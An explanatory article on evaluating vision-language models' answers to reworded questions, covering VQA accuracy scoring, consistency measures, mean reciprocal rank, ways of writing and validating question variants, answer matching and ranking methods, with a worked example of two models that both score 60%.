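# Measuring whether vision-language models answer reworded questions consistently: accuracy, consistency scores and mean reciprocal rank

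## Why equal accuracy can hide different behaviour

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that takes an image and text as input and produces text, or scores for candidate texts, as output. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), an introductory book, describes three parts. A visual encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), a language model reads the text and generates the reply, and a fusion mechanism lets the language model use the image vectors as it does so. People use VLMs to caption photographs, read charts and inspect medical scans.

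Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question about an image, such as "How many bikes are there?" or "Is this man crying?" *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) set out the free-form version of the task, in which people ask whatever they like in ordinary language, and published a dataset of about 250,000 images and 760,000 questions. Tests can be multiple-choice or open-ended. In the multiple-choice format, the model picks from a fixed list of answers, which had 18 options per question in the 2015 dataset and often has four, or just yes and no, in later ones. In the open-ended format, the model produces the answer itself.

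### How VQA benchmarks compute accuracy

Accuracy is the share of a model's answers that match the reference answer. For a multiple-choice question with one right option, a program can count the matches. Open answers are harder to score. The survey *Visual question answering* (2025) gives the example of a model answering "dog" when the reference is "dogs", which a strict match may count as an error. People also disagree about what they see, so one person may answer "white" and another "off-white".

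Agrawal and colleagues dealt with the disagreement by collecting ten human answers per question and giving partial credit. If n of the ten people gave the same answer as the model, the credit is min(n/3, 1), so three matching answers are enough for full credit. The benchmark's scoring program is slightly stricter. According to VQA's *Results Format Overview*, it first normalises the answers (lower case, no articles, digits in place of number words) and then averages the credit over the ten sets of nine people formed by leaving out one person at a time. If three people gave the model's answer, seven of the ten sets contain all three and give a credit of 1. The other three sets contain only two and give 2/3, so the average is 0.9.

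The same calculation gives 0.3 for one matching person, 0.6 for two, and 1 for four or more. *The Wisdom of MaSSeS* (Jolly, Pezzelle and colleagues, 2018) lists these values and illustrates them with a question about how the vegetables in a picture are being cut. Four of the ten people said "diced", so that answer scores 100%, while "cubed" scores 60% and "with knife" 30%.

Partial credit complicates any test with reworded questions, because the difference in score between two answers may not match their difference in meaning. A model that changes its answer from "diced" to "cubed" loses 40 points, though the two mean nearly the same thing. Conversely, *Visual Question Answering* (2016), an earlier review of the field, points out that "yes" and "no" can both earn the highest possible score on one question if enough people gave each answer. A model could contradict itself on such a question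 and keep full marks.

### Being right, being the same, and ranking well

An item consists of one image, one question, its reference answer and all variants of that question. A question variant is a changed version of the question that normally keeps the meaning and therefore the right answer.

Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, give an example from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small, openly available VLM. When asked "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?", the model answered "yes", but when asked "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?" about the same picture, it answered "no". The questions mean the same thing, so one answer must be wrong.

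This was no isolated glitch. On NaturalBench, a benchmark of simple questions about photographs, Rosenfeld and colleagues used a language model to write ten rewordings of each question, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave one and the same answer throughout on only 67% of them. (Some of the rewordings may have drifted in meaning, which would make the model look less stable than it is.)

A tester can want to know three things about a model's answers to an item:

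- whether they are right, which accuracy measures;
- whether they are the same for every wording, right or wrong, which is consistency;
- whether the right answer stays near the top when the model ranks all the candidates, which mean reciprocal rank (MRR) measures.

If a question has a single right answer and a model gives it for every wording, the model is also consistent. Once the model makes errors, its accuracy and consistency can differ. For example, a model that answers "yes" to everything never changes its answer, and *Visual Question Answering* reports that this policy scores 71% on yes/no questions under the human-agreement rule, even though "yes" is the majority answer to only 58% of them.

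Still, accuracy carries some information about stability. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), a study of how models respond to reordered multiple-choice options, found that more accurate models changed their answers less, with a rank correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and flip rate. The study also notes that a low flip rate does not imply high accuracy, since a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer to an item never flips on it. A correlation across models of very different quality is also little help in choosing between two models of similar quality.

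In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested VLMs on questions about chest X-rays. On one image collection, a fine-tuned version of Google's MedGemma-4B and a model named LLaVA-Rad had similar accuracy, 84.3% and 82.9%, but rewording changed 3.3% of the MedGemma model's answers and 9.9% of LLaVA-Rad's. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that some VLMs that judge robot behaviour were accurate on average but changed their verdict under equivalent instructions, while others were steady under rewording but made systematic errors.

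When a model scores every candidate answer instead of naming just one, the ranking matters, but accuracy depends only on the top place. A right answer counts as an error whether it is ranked second or last, although a person reading a shortlist of two would find it only if it was ranked second.

### What this means for someone who asks only once

Most users ask a question once, in whatever words come to mind, and never learn what answers other wordings would have produced. In *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*, Shah, Chen and colleagues (2019) argued for studying rewording partly because different people will phrase the same question differently.

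If a model is right 60% of the time on every wording, a person with a randomly chosen question has a 60% chance of a right answer, however the errors are distributed. But consistency determines how far a test result applies when a user words the question differently. Suppose a hospital has checked that a model answers "Is there a pneumothorax?" correctly on a given X-ray. The result helps a doctor who asks about a "collapsed lung" only if the model gives the same answer to both wordings. Sadanandan and Behzadan use this pair of questions as their example of a "no" that turns into a "yes", and they note that two clinicians who get opposite answers to equivalent questions have no reason to trust either answer.

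If a model gives the same answer however a question is worded, that is also evidence that the answer is correct. In the NaturalBench test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right on about 79% of all questions and on 85% of those where rewording never changed its answer, which implies that it was right on roughly 66% of the rest. A user who asks a question only once cannot tell which group it belongs to.

Asking the question again in different words can expose some errors, because conflicting answers can't both be right. Matching answers are weaker evidence, since a model can give the same wrong answer both times.

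### Two models that both score 60%

The following made-up example has five items. Each item has four candidate answers, exactly one of which is right, and four wordings, the original (W1) and three rewordings (W2 to W4). Shah and colleagues used the same layout when they collected three human rewordings for each of 40,504 questions. In the table, 1 means a right answer and 0 means a wrong one.

| Item | A, W1 | A, W2 | A, W3 | A, W4 | B, W1 | B, W2 | B, W3 | B, W4 |
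|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Model A is right on every wording of items 1 to 3. For each of items 4 and 5, it gives the same wrong answer to every wording. Model B is right on two or three of the four wordings of every item, and its wrong answers to any one item are all the same.

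On the original wording, both models answer items 1, 2 and 3 correctly and items 4 and 5 incorrectly. A benchmark that uses only the original questions therefore cannot distinguish A from B, even if someone compares their results item by item.

Accuracy does not fall for either model when the questions are reworded. For B, this is because the correct answers it gains and loses cancel out. Compared with W1, B loses item 3 and gains item 4 under W2, loses item 2 and gains item 5 under W3, and loses items 1 and 3 and gains items 4 and 5 under W4.

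In general, let L be the number of items that a model gets right on the original wording and wrong on a rewording, let G be the number it gets wrong on the original and right on the rewording, and let N be the number of items. Then

accuracy on the rewording − accuracy on the original = (G − L) / N.

For A, both G and L are zero. For B they are 1 and 1, or 2 and 2. The difference in accuracy is zero in every case, and it would stay zero in a test with a thousand items as long as G and L were equal. A larger test makes the estimate of G − L more precise, but it does not recover G and L separately. Moves from one wrong answer to another appear in neither number, so they leave accuracy unchanged without any cancelling at all. (B makes no such moves.)

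In real models, the changes caused by rewording do not always cancel out. Shah and colleagues found that MUTAN, a VQA model of the 2010s, fell from 59.1% accuracy on original questions to 46.9% on reworded ones. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested eight wordings of "What color is the {object}?" on 100 samples. The success rate of the VLM InternVL-26B dropped to 55–57% on "Can you tell me the color of the {object}?" and "Describe the color of the {object} in the image", but stayed above 76% on the others. Accuracy is therefore worth computing for each wording, because it catches failures that all shift accuracy in the same direction.

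Near-complete cancellation also occurs in real evaluations. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three VLMs and one text-only language model reworded multiple-choice questions about tissue slides. For all four systems, the change in accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the answers to between 8% and 23% of the items changed. Some of these changes may have been from one wrong option to another, rather than gains offset by losses.

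Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, show this pattern in text-only language models. They compared the grade for each model's answer to the original question with its most frequent grade across all wordings of that question. For GPT-4o on a set of mathematics problems, accuracy was 79.2% by either method, but the two grades differed on 9.7% of the questions. For a much smaller model, Qwen-3 1.7B, on a set of factual questions, accuracy was 16.9% by either method, but the grades differed on 23.1%. Faghih and colleagues attribute the equal accuracy to errors that offset each other. In the factual test, some of the differences could also be between a wrong answer and a refusal, which were graded separately.

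They also found that larger models within one family answered more consistently, so these percentages may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026, which neither study tested. The formula still applies to any model.

For every wording, each model ranks all four candidates and gives the one it ranks first as its answer. When the models are wrong, A ranks the right answer fourth and B ranks it second, which affects their ranking scores.

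## Writing question variants and checking that they mean the same

To test a model's consistency, a tester needs several versions of each question and must know how their right answers relate. Suppose a photograph shows a man wearing a coat and carrying an umbrella. The question is "What is the man wearing?", and the options are (A) coat, (B) apron, (C) jersey and (D) swimsuit. The table has an example of each common kind of variant.

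| Kind of variant | Example |
|---|---|
| Human rephrasing | "What does the man have on?" |
| Rephrasing by a language model | "Which item of clothing is the man wearing?" |
| Synonym substitution | "What is the guy wearing?" |
| Translation (here into German) | "Was trägt der Mann?" |
| Reordered answer options | Same question, with (A) jersey, (B) swimsuit, (C) coat, (D) apron |
| Added irrelevant text | "Today is Tuesday. What is the man wearing?" |
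| Added related text | "The man is waiting for a bus. What is he wearing?" |

Human rephrasings resemble what users type, but they cost the most. Shah and colleagues showed people each question with its right answer and asked them to reword the question without changing the answer. In a trial of different instructions on 50 questions, people wrote the best rephrasings when they saw only examples of invalid ones. Whitehead, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Lexical Perturbations for Consistent Visual Question Answering*, object that many of these rephrasings only add filler, while others change both the vocabulary and the sentence structure. If the model's answer then changes, the tester can't tell which change caused it. This matters less for predicting how a model will respond to real users, who also change several things at once.

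A language model can write rewordings at almost no cost. *MM-R3* (Chou, Chandhok and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to write three for each question, and Sadanandan and Behzadan used GPT-4 to write five or six. The model sometimes changes a question's meaning, so someone has to check the rewordings.

Synonym substitution needs only a dictionary and a program, and it changes one thing at a time, but it is a mild test. Sadanandan and Behzadan found that answers changed in 6–8% of cases after a synonym swap, in 10–15% after a change of sentence structure, and in 25–35% after a change of framing, such as from "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?". A model will therefore look more consistent on synonyms alone than on a mixture of rewordings.

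Translated questions also test how well the model handles the other language, so a changed answer may have little to do with wording. Some testers use back-translation, which means translating the question back into the original language to get a reworded version. The German verb "tragen" means both "to wear" and "to carry", so "What is the man wearing?" can become "Was trägt der Mann?" and come back as "What is the man carrying?", to which the right answer is "an umbrella". Whitehead and colleagues found such changes in meaning in back-translated questions and considered them too noisy for a benchmark.

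Reordering the options doesn't change the wording of the question, so its meaning stays the same. The tester has to compare the content of the answers, not their letters. In the table, the coat moves from A to C, so a consistent model that chose the coat will change its answer from A to C. Options such as "both A and B" refer to positions, so the tester has to rewrite or remove them.

Adding text to a question tests whether a model can ignore irrelevant details. In *Analyzing the Sensitivity of Vision Language Models in Visual Question Answering*, Shah, Balaji and colleagues (2025) added modifiers to human-written questions, violating the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation (for example, to say no more than necessary). People can usually still understand such questions with some extra effort. In their initial results, GPT-4o, Claude-3.5-Sonnet and Gemini-1.5-Flash all did worse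 on the modified questions. Related text needs more care than irrelevant text because it can count as evidence. For example, "The man has just come in from the cold" makes "coat" a better guess even without the picture.

### Ordinary wordings and worst cases

Chou and colleagues use only wordings that a typical user might produce, and they treat consistency as an average over these wordings. A tester can instead estimate the worst case by generating many wordings and keeping those that make the model fail. The worst case matters if someone might try to fool the model or if a single failure would have serious consequences.

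*Rephrase Before You Act* (2026), a study of models that control robots, describes a search of this kind. A VLM writes 16 rewordings of an instruction, and the robot attempts the task several times with each. The VLM then uses all the scores so far to write 16 more, for three rounds in total. The study kept the best wording, but the same procedure could look for the worst. One model succeeded in all 50 attempts at "fire up the stove" but in only 6% of attempts at "turn on the stove". In *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026), a guided search exposed more wrong predictions than random changes did.

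A search that tries more wordings is more likely to find one that changes the model's answer, so its results are not comparable with results from ordinary variants. Suppose that each rewording has an independent 5% chance of changing the answer. For the same model, a tester would find a change on 5% of items with one rewording per item, 14% with three, and 91% with 48 (three rounds of 16). Researchers who report results from searched variants should therefore state how many wordings the search tried.

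Searching also makes invalid wordings a bigger problem. If 7% of the candidates don't mean the same as the original, a search through 48 will include three or four of them. Even a perfect model would answer these differently, so a search for changed answers tends to select them. People need to check the wordings it returns.

### Stating in advance how the answer should change

Some question variants should keep the original answer, and others should change it. Metamorphic testing, a method from software engineering, covers both cases. The tester runs a program on related inputs and checks whether the outputs relate as they should. The method is used when a program's correct output is unknown or impractical to determine, which engineers call the oracle problem. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) credits the idea to the software researcher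 T. Y. Chen.

The rule that connects them is a metamorphic relation. In the definition that *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) uses, a relation has two parts: if the inputs stand in relation Rᵢ, the outputs should stand in relation Rₒ. For VQA, let M(I, q) be the model's answer to question q about image I, and let q′ be the variant. The expected relation may be:

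- the same answer, M(I, q′) = M(I, q), as for "What is the man wearing?" and "What does the man have on?";
- the opposite answer, M(I, q′) = not M(I, q), as for "Is the window open?" and "Is the window closed?";
- an answer that differs in a stated way, such as M(I, q′) ≤ M(I, q) for "How many people are there?" and "How many people are wearing hats?".

*Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) describes a general version of the last case, in which the output for the changed input should be a subset of the original output.

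None of these checks requires a reference answer, so a tester can run them on unlabelled images, but a violation doesn't show which of the two answers is wrong. The tester should write down the relation before seeing any answers. Otherwise, they can too easily decide afterwards that an inconvenient variant meant something different.

#### Synonyms and antonyms in VQA P2

Whitehead and colleagues built VQA P2, a set of 36,175 variants of questions from the VQA v2 benchmark, using rules from the Paraphrase Database, which contains over 100 million paraphrases mined from text, and WordNet, a dictionary that links words by meaning. Synonym variants replace one word ("car" becomes "automobile") and paraphrase variants replace a phrase ("participating in" becomes "taking part in"). Both keep the original question's reference answer. Antonym variants replace an adjective or verb with its opposite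 ("open" becomes "closed") and take the opposite answer.

Replacing a word with its antonym reverses the answer only if the question asks directly about the property the word describes. In "What's near the open window?", replacing "open" with "closed" changes which window the question is about, so the old answer doesn't determine the new one. Whitehead and colleagues therefore used antonyms only in yes/no questions that begin with "Is the", "Are these" and similar words.

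A model that answers "yes" to both "Is the window open?" and "Is the window closed?" contradicts itself, but a count of identical answers would score it as perfectly consistent. Such failures aren't rare, since the four models that Whitehead and colleagues tested lost 10 to 12 points of accuracy on antonyms.

The rules can fail, however. One of them turns "full" into "empty", but a half-full glass is neither, so the right answer to both "Is the glass full?" and "Is the glass empty?" is "no". The synonym rules also allowed replacing a word with one it merely implies, which could turn "dog" into "animal". "How many dogs are there?" and "How many animals are there?" have different answers if the picture also contains a cat.

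*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025), which edits captions instead of questions, bars its paraphrase rules from changing any word on the lists it uses for meaning-changing edits. This prevents some accidental changes in meaning.

#### MetaRA's four relations

*MetaRA* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applied metamorphic testing to VQA with four relations. Each relation combines a rewording of the question with a change to the image, and the answer should stay the same. The failure rate is the share of changed image-question pairs that a model answers wrongly. The table gives averages over models for questions that need outside knowledge and for questions about text in images, such as documents, charts and signs.

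| Change to the image, besides the rewording | Failure rate, knowledge questions | Failure rate, text questions |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, rotation or scaling | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| Local change to an object (for text-rich images, a mirror flip) | 7.2% | 11.3% |
| New background or artistic style | 9.1% | 9.3% |
| Added caption or label | 5.8% | 13.5% |

On knowledge questions, the 18 systems ranged from 5.8% (VLM-PRF, built on InternVL3-8B) to 12.5% (LLaVA-1.5), with Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 9.0%. On text questions, the 13 models ranged from 8.0% (TextHawk2) to 14.4% (LLaVA-1.5). These are final averages. The paper also labels its figures for each dataset "failure rate", but most of those look like accuracies.

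Xu and colleagues conclude that models handle mild and global image changes well but handle local changes and added text badly. Their averages support this only for text questions. On knowledge questions, new backgrounds and styles caused the most failures, and added text caused the fewest.

The expected relation has to suit the question as well as the image, and with a mirror flip it may not. For a book called "Vermont Beautiful", one model read the title from the flipped cover as "TNOMREV LUFITUAEB". That counts as a failure, although it is what the flipped picture shows. Changing the shade of an object would cause a similar problem for a question about its colour.

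MetaRA also can't isolate the effect of wording, because every test changes the image too. Xu and colleagues left out tests that change only the question or only the image, on the grounds that earlier studies had covered them. To measure the effect of wording alone, a tester would have to run the same rewordings on the unchanged images.

Their formulas also compare each answer with the correct one, although they present the method as working without reference answers. For models A and B from the earlier example, a failure rate of this kind over wordings W2 to W4 is 40% for both (6 wrong answers out of 15), so it does not distinguish them. It does if the tester counts only the items that a model got right on W1, because A then fails on none of nine answers and B on four.

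### Who decides that two questions mean the same

Judges can apply a strict or a loose standard. Under the strict standard, two questions must have the same answer for every possible image, while under the loose one they need to match only for the image in the test. "What is the dog lying on?" and "What is the animal lying on?" fail the strict standard but pass the loose one if the dog is the only animal in the image.

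Sadanandan and Behzadan used the strict standard. GPT-4 wrote five or six rewordings of each question. GPT-5-mini then compared each rewording with the original and kept it only if both would have the same yes/no answer for every possible chest X-ray. An average of 3.5 rewordings per question remained. Applying this standard requires no image, and the approved variants can be reused with other images.

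Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from a different company, assessed 500 of the pairs as a check on the judge and agreed with it on 458 (91.6%). This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because two judges who each approved 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82%, and judges that miss the same kinds of error agree even when both are wrong. Sadanandan and Behzadan acknowledge that formal human judgement would strengthen the validation.

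The paper's figures on negation are also inconsistent. It reports that the judge rejected 93.3% of the rewordings with negation patterns, but a breakdown of the filtered dataset lists 16,714 of them. At that rejection rate, GPT-4 would have had to write about 249,000 such rewordings to leave that many, but six rewordings of every question make only about 161,000 in total. Perhaps the label in the breakdown includes harmless changes of framing. The discrepancy matters because variants with this label changed the models' answers most often.

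A judge applying the loose standard has to see the image. The image also reveals ambiguity that isn't clear from the words alone. *Rephrase Before You Act* dropped eight sets of instructions because they were ambiguous in the scene. For Shah and colleagues' dataset, people compared every rephrasing with the original question. They rejected 1,320 of 121,512 (about 1%), and other people rewrote those. Shah and colleagues do not mention showing these judges the image.

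Xu and colleagues report no human check of MetaRA's rewordings. If even a few percent of the rewordings were invalid, they could account for a large part of the 6% to 14% failure rates.

### How a few invalid rewordings add up

Chou and colleagues had people check 300 sampled rewordings, and 93% meant the same as the original. But an item usually has several rewordings, and one bad one is enough to spoil it. If errors are independent, the chance that all three rewordings of an item are valid is

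0.93³ ≈ 0.80.

About one item in five then has at least one invalid rewording, and a model that understands every question may be wrongly marked inconsistent on it. If each of m rewordings is valid with probability v, the share of affected items is 1 − vᵐ. With ten rewordings per item and the same v, 52% of items are affected.

The figure of one in five is uncertain. A sample of 300 gives the 93% a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the share of affected items could be from 12% to 27%. Errors may also not be independent, since some questions are harder to reword than others. The share of affected items would be only 7% if invalid rewordings always occurred together, and 21% if no item had more than one. An invalid rewording doesn't always change the right answer, so fewer items are wrongly marked inconsistent than are affected.

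Such errors affect some models more than others. A model that responds to the changed meaning gives a different answer and loses points, while one that answers "yes" to every question loses none. Invalid rewordings can therefore reverse a comparison between two models, as well as adding noise to it.

Checking only the rewordings that changed an answer saves work but introduces a bias, because the tester removes invalid variants that count against the model and keeps those that count in its favour. It is better to check a random sample, or every variant, before any model is tested.

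### Common faults in rewordings

Chou and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the right answer to each question and asked for rewordings with the same answer. This helps to preserve the meaning, but a rewording may reveal the answer or hint at it. For example, if the original asks what material some copper vessels are made of, a rewording might ask about the "reddish metal". A program can search each variant for the words of the answer. To catch subtler hints, a tester can give a model both versions without the image and check whether it answers the reworded one correctly more often.

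Rewording can also remove ambiguity. One of Chou and colleagues' questions is "How old do you have to be in Canada to do this?", and a rewording is about the age at which people are "legally allowed" to do it. The original could also be about a club's rules or a manufacturer's advice, so if a model answers the two questions differently, both answers may be correct.

Another rewording adds a possible meaning. The original asks about organisations that "do not plan to use" social media to screen employees, and the rewording asks about those that "do not currently use or have no intention of using" it. An organisation that doesn't use social media yet but plans to would be counted only under the rewording. A rewording can also change the form of the expected answer. When "What is the material used to make the vessels in this picture?" became "Can you identify the material from which the vessels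 in the picture were made?", some models answered "yes", which answers the literal question but doesn't match the expected answer, "copper".

Similarity scores don't reliably catch these problems. A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that represents a sentence's meaning, and many testers accept a rewording if its embedding is close enough to the original's. Sadanandan and Behzadan describe a cosine similarity threshold of 0.90 (where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction), which they chose after inspecting 100 pairs by hand. But two questions with opposite meanings can have similar embeddings because they share a topic and most of their words. In Sadanandan and Behzadan's data, rewordings with negation patterns were only slightly further from the original on average than synonym substitutions were (a distance of 0.274 against 0.237), and the two ranges overlapped.

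They therefore added a rule that discards a pair if only one of its questions contains a term such as "rule out", "exclude" or "absent". Without this rule, a model that answers "yes" to "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "no" to "Can a pneumothorax be ruled out?" would count as inconsistent, although the answers agree.

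## Collecting answers and rankings that can be compared

The tester asks the model each version of the question with the same image and compares the replies. Measuring accuracy requires a rule for deciding whether a reply matches the reference answer, and measuring consistency requires a rule for deciding whether two replies match each other. A poor rule can make a consistent model look inconsistent or hide real changes in a model's answers.

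### Deciding whether two answers match

Multiple-choice replies are the easiest to compare. A program finds the letter in the reply and looks up which option it stood for in that variant. Finding the letter is the step more likely to go wrong. If the jersey is option A and the coat is option C, a program that takes the first standalone capital letter will record the reply "A coat" as the jersey.

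For short open answers, a program can normalise the text and then require an exact match. Rosenfeld and colleagues ignored capitals and removed final full stops and unneeded spaces. They used only questions that had a few fixed answers or included an instruction to reply with one word or phrase. Normalising makes "Yes." match "yes", but a model that sometimes adds a detail, as in "yes, two of them", still looks inconsistent. Keeping only the first word would fix this, but it would also treat "two dogs" and "two cats" as the same answer.

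A looser rule accepts any reply that contains the reference answer. Chou and colleagues computed accuracy this way for MM-R3, ignoring capitalization. The rule accepts "yes, two of them" when the reference is "yes". But it also wrongly accepts "not copper" for "copper", and "north face" for "no", because "north" begins with "no". It can also be too strict. If the reference is "person", the reply "baseball player" scores zero.

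Chou, Chandhok and colleagues (2026) later used fuzzy matching in *Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models*. This method compares the characters of two strings and accepts them as a match if they score above a threshold, here 85 out of 100. It matches "udder" with "udders", which one model gave as answers to two wordings of the same question. But it also matches "10 people" with "12 people", which share eight of their nine characters and score about 89.

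The choice of rule can change a published accuracy by several percentage points. On the MM-R3 questions, the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 scored 31.0% when replies had to contain the reference answer and 36.2% under fuzzy matching. Both papers used the same rule to measure agreement between the model's answers and got about 48.5%, so the model had probably not changed much.

Sentence similarity compares meanings instead of characters. Chou and colleagues used Sentence-BERT, a model that computes sentence embeddings, and treated two replies as the same if their similarity was above 0.7. "Person" and "baseball player" have a similarity of 0.544, so they count as different at this threshold, though they would get partial credit if the tester averaged similarities. The method could also count opposite answers as the same, since "on the left" and "on the right" may have similar embeddings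 for the same reason that opposite questions do. In another part of MM-R3, models had to name an object behind a mask, and many replies repeated words from the question, beginning with something like "the masked region is", which made different answers look alike. Chou and colleagues removed such phrases before computing the similarity.

Matching answers by a threshold can also produce overlapping groups. "Bus lane" may match "bus lanes", and "bus lanes" may match "buses can travel independently on bus lanes", while the first and third don't match each other. *Test-Time Consistency* lists all three as replies for a single item. A tester who uses a threshold should therefore count matching pairs, since the number of distinct answers may depend on the order in which they are compared.

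Another option is to give a language model the question and both replies and ask whether the replies mean the same thing. The model can then take the question into account. For example, "shirt" and "t-shirt" are the same answer to "What is he wearing?" but different answers to "Is that a shirt or a t-shirt?". The model's verdict may depend on which reply comes first, so the tester should try both orders on a sample and have people check some of the verdicts. The model should compare the replies directly rather than only grade each one as right or wrong, because "apron" and "swimsuit" could both be graded wrong and would then seem to agree.

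Asking for short answers in a fixed format prevents many of these problems. Chou and colleagues put "Please answer the question with a very-short answer" before every question. The format has to stay the same across variants because it can affect the answer. *Tinted Frames* (2026) took questions that VLMs had answered correctly in open form and asked them again as yes/no or multiple-choice questions. On GQA, a set of questions about objects in photographs and how they relate, Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and GLM-4.1V each got more than 15% of these questions wrong after the change. The surrounding instructions can also affect the answer. SlideChat, the most stable of the four systems Zhang and colleagues tested, changed a quarter of its answers when only the sentence framing the question varied.

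### Obtaining a ranking of the candidates

A single reply shows only the model's first choice. To get the full ranking used to calculate MRR, a tester can rank every candidate answer by the probability the model assigns it, ask the model for an ordered list, or repeat the question many times and count how often the model gives each answer.

#### Scoring candidates by probability

A VLM writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it computes a probability for every possible next token. For a candidate c with tokens c₁ to cₙ, image I and question q, the score is

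log P(c | I, q) = Σₜ log P(cₜ | I, q, c₁, …, cₜ₋₁).

The tester computes the model's probability for each candidate answer and sorts the candidates by it. The method needs no text matching and has no randomness, but it tends to rank short candidates higher because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than one.

Suppose "coat" is one token with probability 0.10. "Leather jacket" is two tokens, with probability 0.08 for "leather" and 0.90 for "jacket" after it. The scores are log 0.10 = −2.30 and log (0.08 × 0.90) = −2.63, so "coat" ranks higher. Length normalisation divides each score by the number of tokens, which raises "leather jacket" to −1.32 and puts it first. This can overcorrect, because it favours phrases whose later words are easy to predict. After "Golden Gate", for example, "Bridge" has a log probability close to zero, so including it raises the average.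 Neither the raw nor the normalised score is right for every list of candidates, so the tester should choose one before the test, use it for every model, and check whether the other would change the conclusion.

If the question lists its options, the tester can score only the letters A to D, which normally take one token each. But the scores can be distorted by option-letter bias, a tendency to choose a letter regardless of the option it labels. This bias can be mistaken for skill when the right answers are unevenly spread over the letters. Zhang and colleagues report that, on one set of questions about tissue slides, always choosing the letter that is most often correct would score 40.7%.

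Rotating the options reduces the bias caused by a model's preference for certain answer letters. With four options, the tester asks the question in four orders, so that every option has every letter once, and averages each option's scores. Suppose the score of option c under letter ℓ is u(c) + b(ℓ), where u(c) depends only on the option and b(ℓ) is the preference for the letter. Every average then contains the same four values of b, so the ranking depends only on u. The bias cancels exactly only if a letter adds the same amount to every option. The tester should also use the same four orders for every wording, because otherwise an effect of order could look like an effect of wording.

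#### Asking for a list and counting answers

Wang, Wang and Huang (2025), in *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, had text-only models write out a ranking by giving them eight worked examples that ended with a line such as "A > B > D > C". For open questions, the model also supplied the candidates. One example, about the language used in Cameroon, ranks French above English although its explanation calls both official languages, so the order of two equally good answers is arbitrary. Supplying the candidates is safer for a VQA test, because a model that writes its own may leave out the right answer for some wordings of the question.

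Wang and colleagues collected eight rankings per question and combined them, for example by averaging each candidate's reciprocal rank. Choosing the candidate with the highest average instead of the most frequent single answer raised LLaMA-3.2-3B's mean accuracy on six datasets from 62.5% to 65.8%. This suggests that the ranks below first place contain useful information. But the ranking prompts also included discussion of the rejected options' merits, which alone might have improved the answers.

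Counting needs no special prompt. The tester asks the same question many times with random decoding and ranks the candidate answers by how often the model gives them. Unlikely answers are hard to rank this way. An answer with a 5% probability is absent from ten samples 60% of the time and from twenty samples 36% of the time.

#### Ties and closed models

Ranking candidates by counting samples produces many ties. If ten samples contain "coat" six times and "jersey" four times, "apron" and "swimsuit" tie for last place with zero. Wang and colleagues broke ties in their votes by comparing log-probabilities. If log-probabilities are unavailable, a tester can give each tied candidate the average of the group's reciprocal ranks, here (1/3 + 1/4)/2 ≈ 0.29. Leaving ties in the order of the data file can inflate scores, because a model that scores all candidates equally will get a perfect result if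 the file lists the right answer first.

Many closed models return text without probabilities. Some return probabilities for the few most likely next tokens, which may be enough to rank four option letters. Otherwise the tester has to use lists or counts. When answers tied, Wang and colleagues asked the closed models to choose between them. Rankings from different methods are not comparable, so if any model is closed, the tester should use a method that works for all of them.

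### Separating the effect of wording from chance

In the earlier example, model B answers item 3 correctly on W1 and W3 and incorrectly on W2 and W4. The wording may have caused the difference, or B's answer may vary at random between two options and would have varied just as much if the tester had asked W1 four times.

The amount of randomness depends on a setting called temperature. At temperature 1, a model picks each token with the probability it computed. At temperature T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At temperature 0.2, for example, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.88 and 0.12. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

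To measure the effect of chance, the tester asks the identical question several times and computes how often two answers agree. Let pₐ be the probability of answer a under one wording and qₐ its probability under another. The expected agreement is

- Σ pₐ² for two answers to the first wording;
- Σ qₐ² for two answers to the second wording;
- Σ pₐqₐ for one answer to each.

If a model answers "coat" with probability 0.8 and "jersey" with probability 0.2 under both wordings, agreement is 0.68 both within each wording and between them. A test that asks each wording only once would find disagreement in 32% of pairs, which readers might wrongly attribute to the wording. If the probabilities were reversed under the second wording, agreement within each wording would still be 0.68, but agreement between them would drop to 0.32. In general, the average agreement within the two wordings minus the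 agreement between them equals ½ Σ (pₐ − qₐ)², where pₐ and qₐ are the probabilities of answer a under the first and second wordings. This difference is zero only if the two wordings give the same probabilities.

We assume that A and B always give the same answer when a question is repeated, so the changes in B's answers between W1 and W4 come entirely from the wording.

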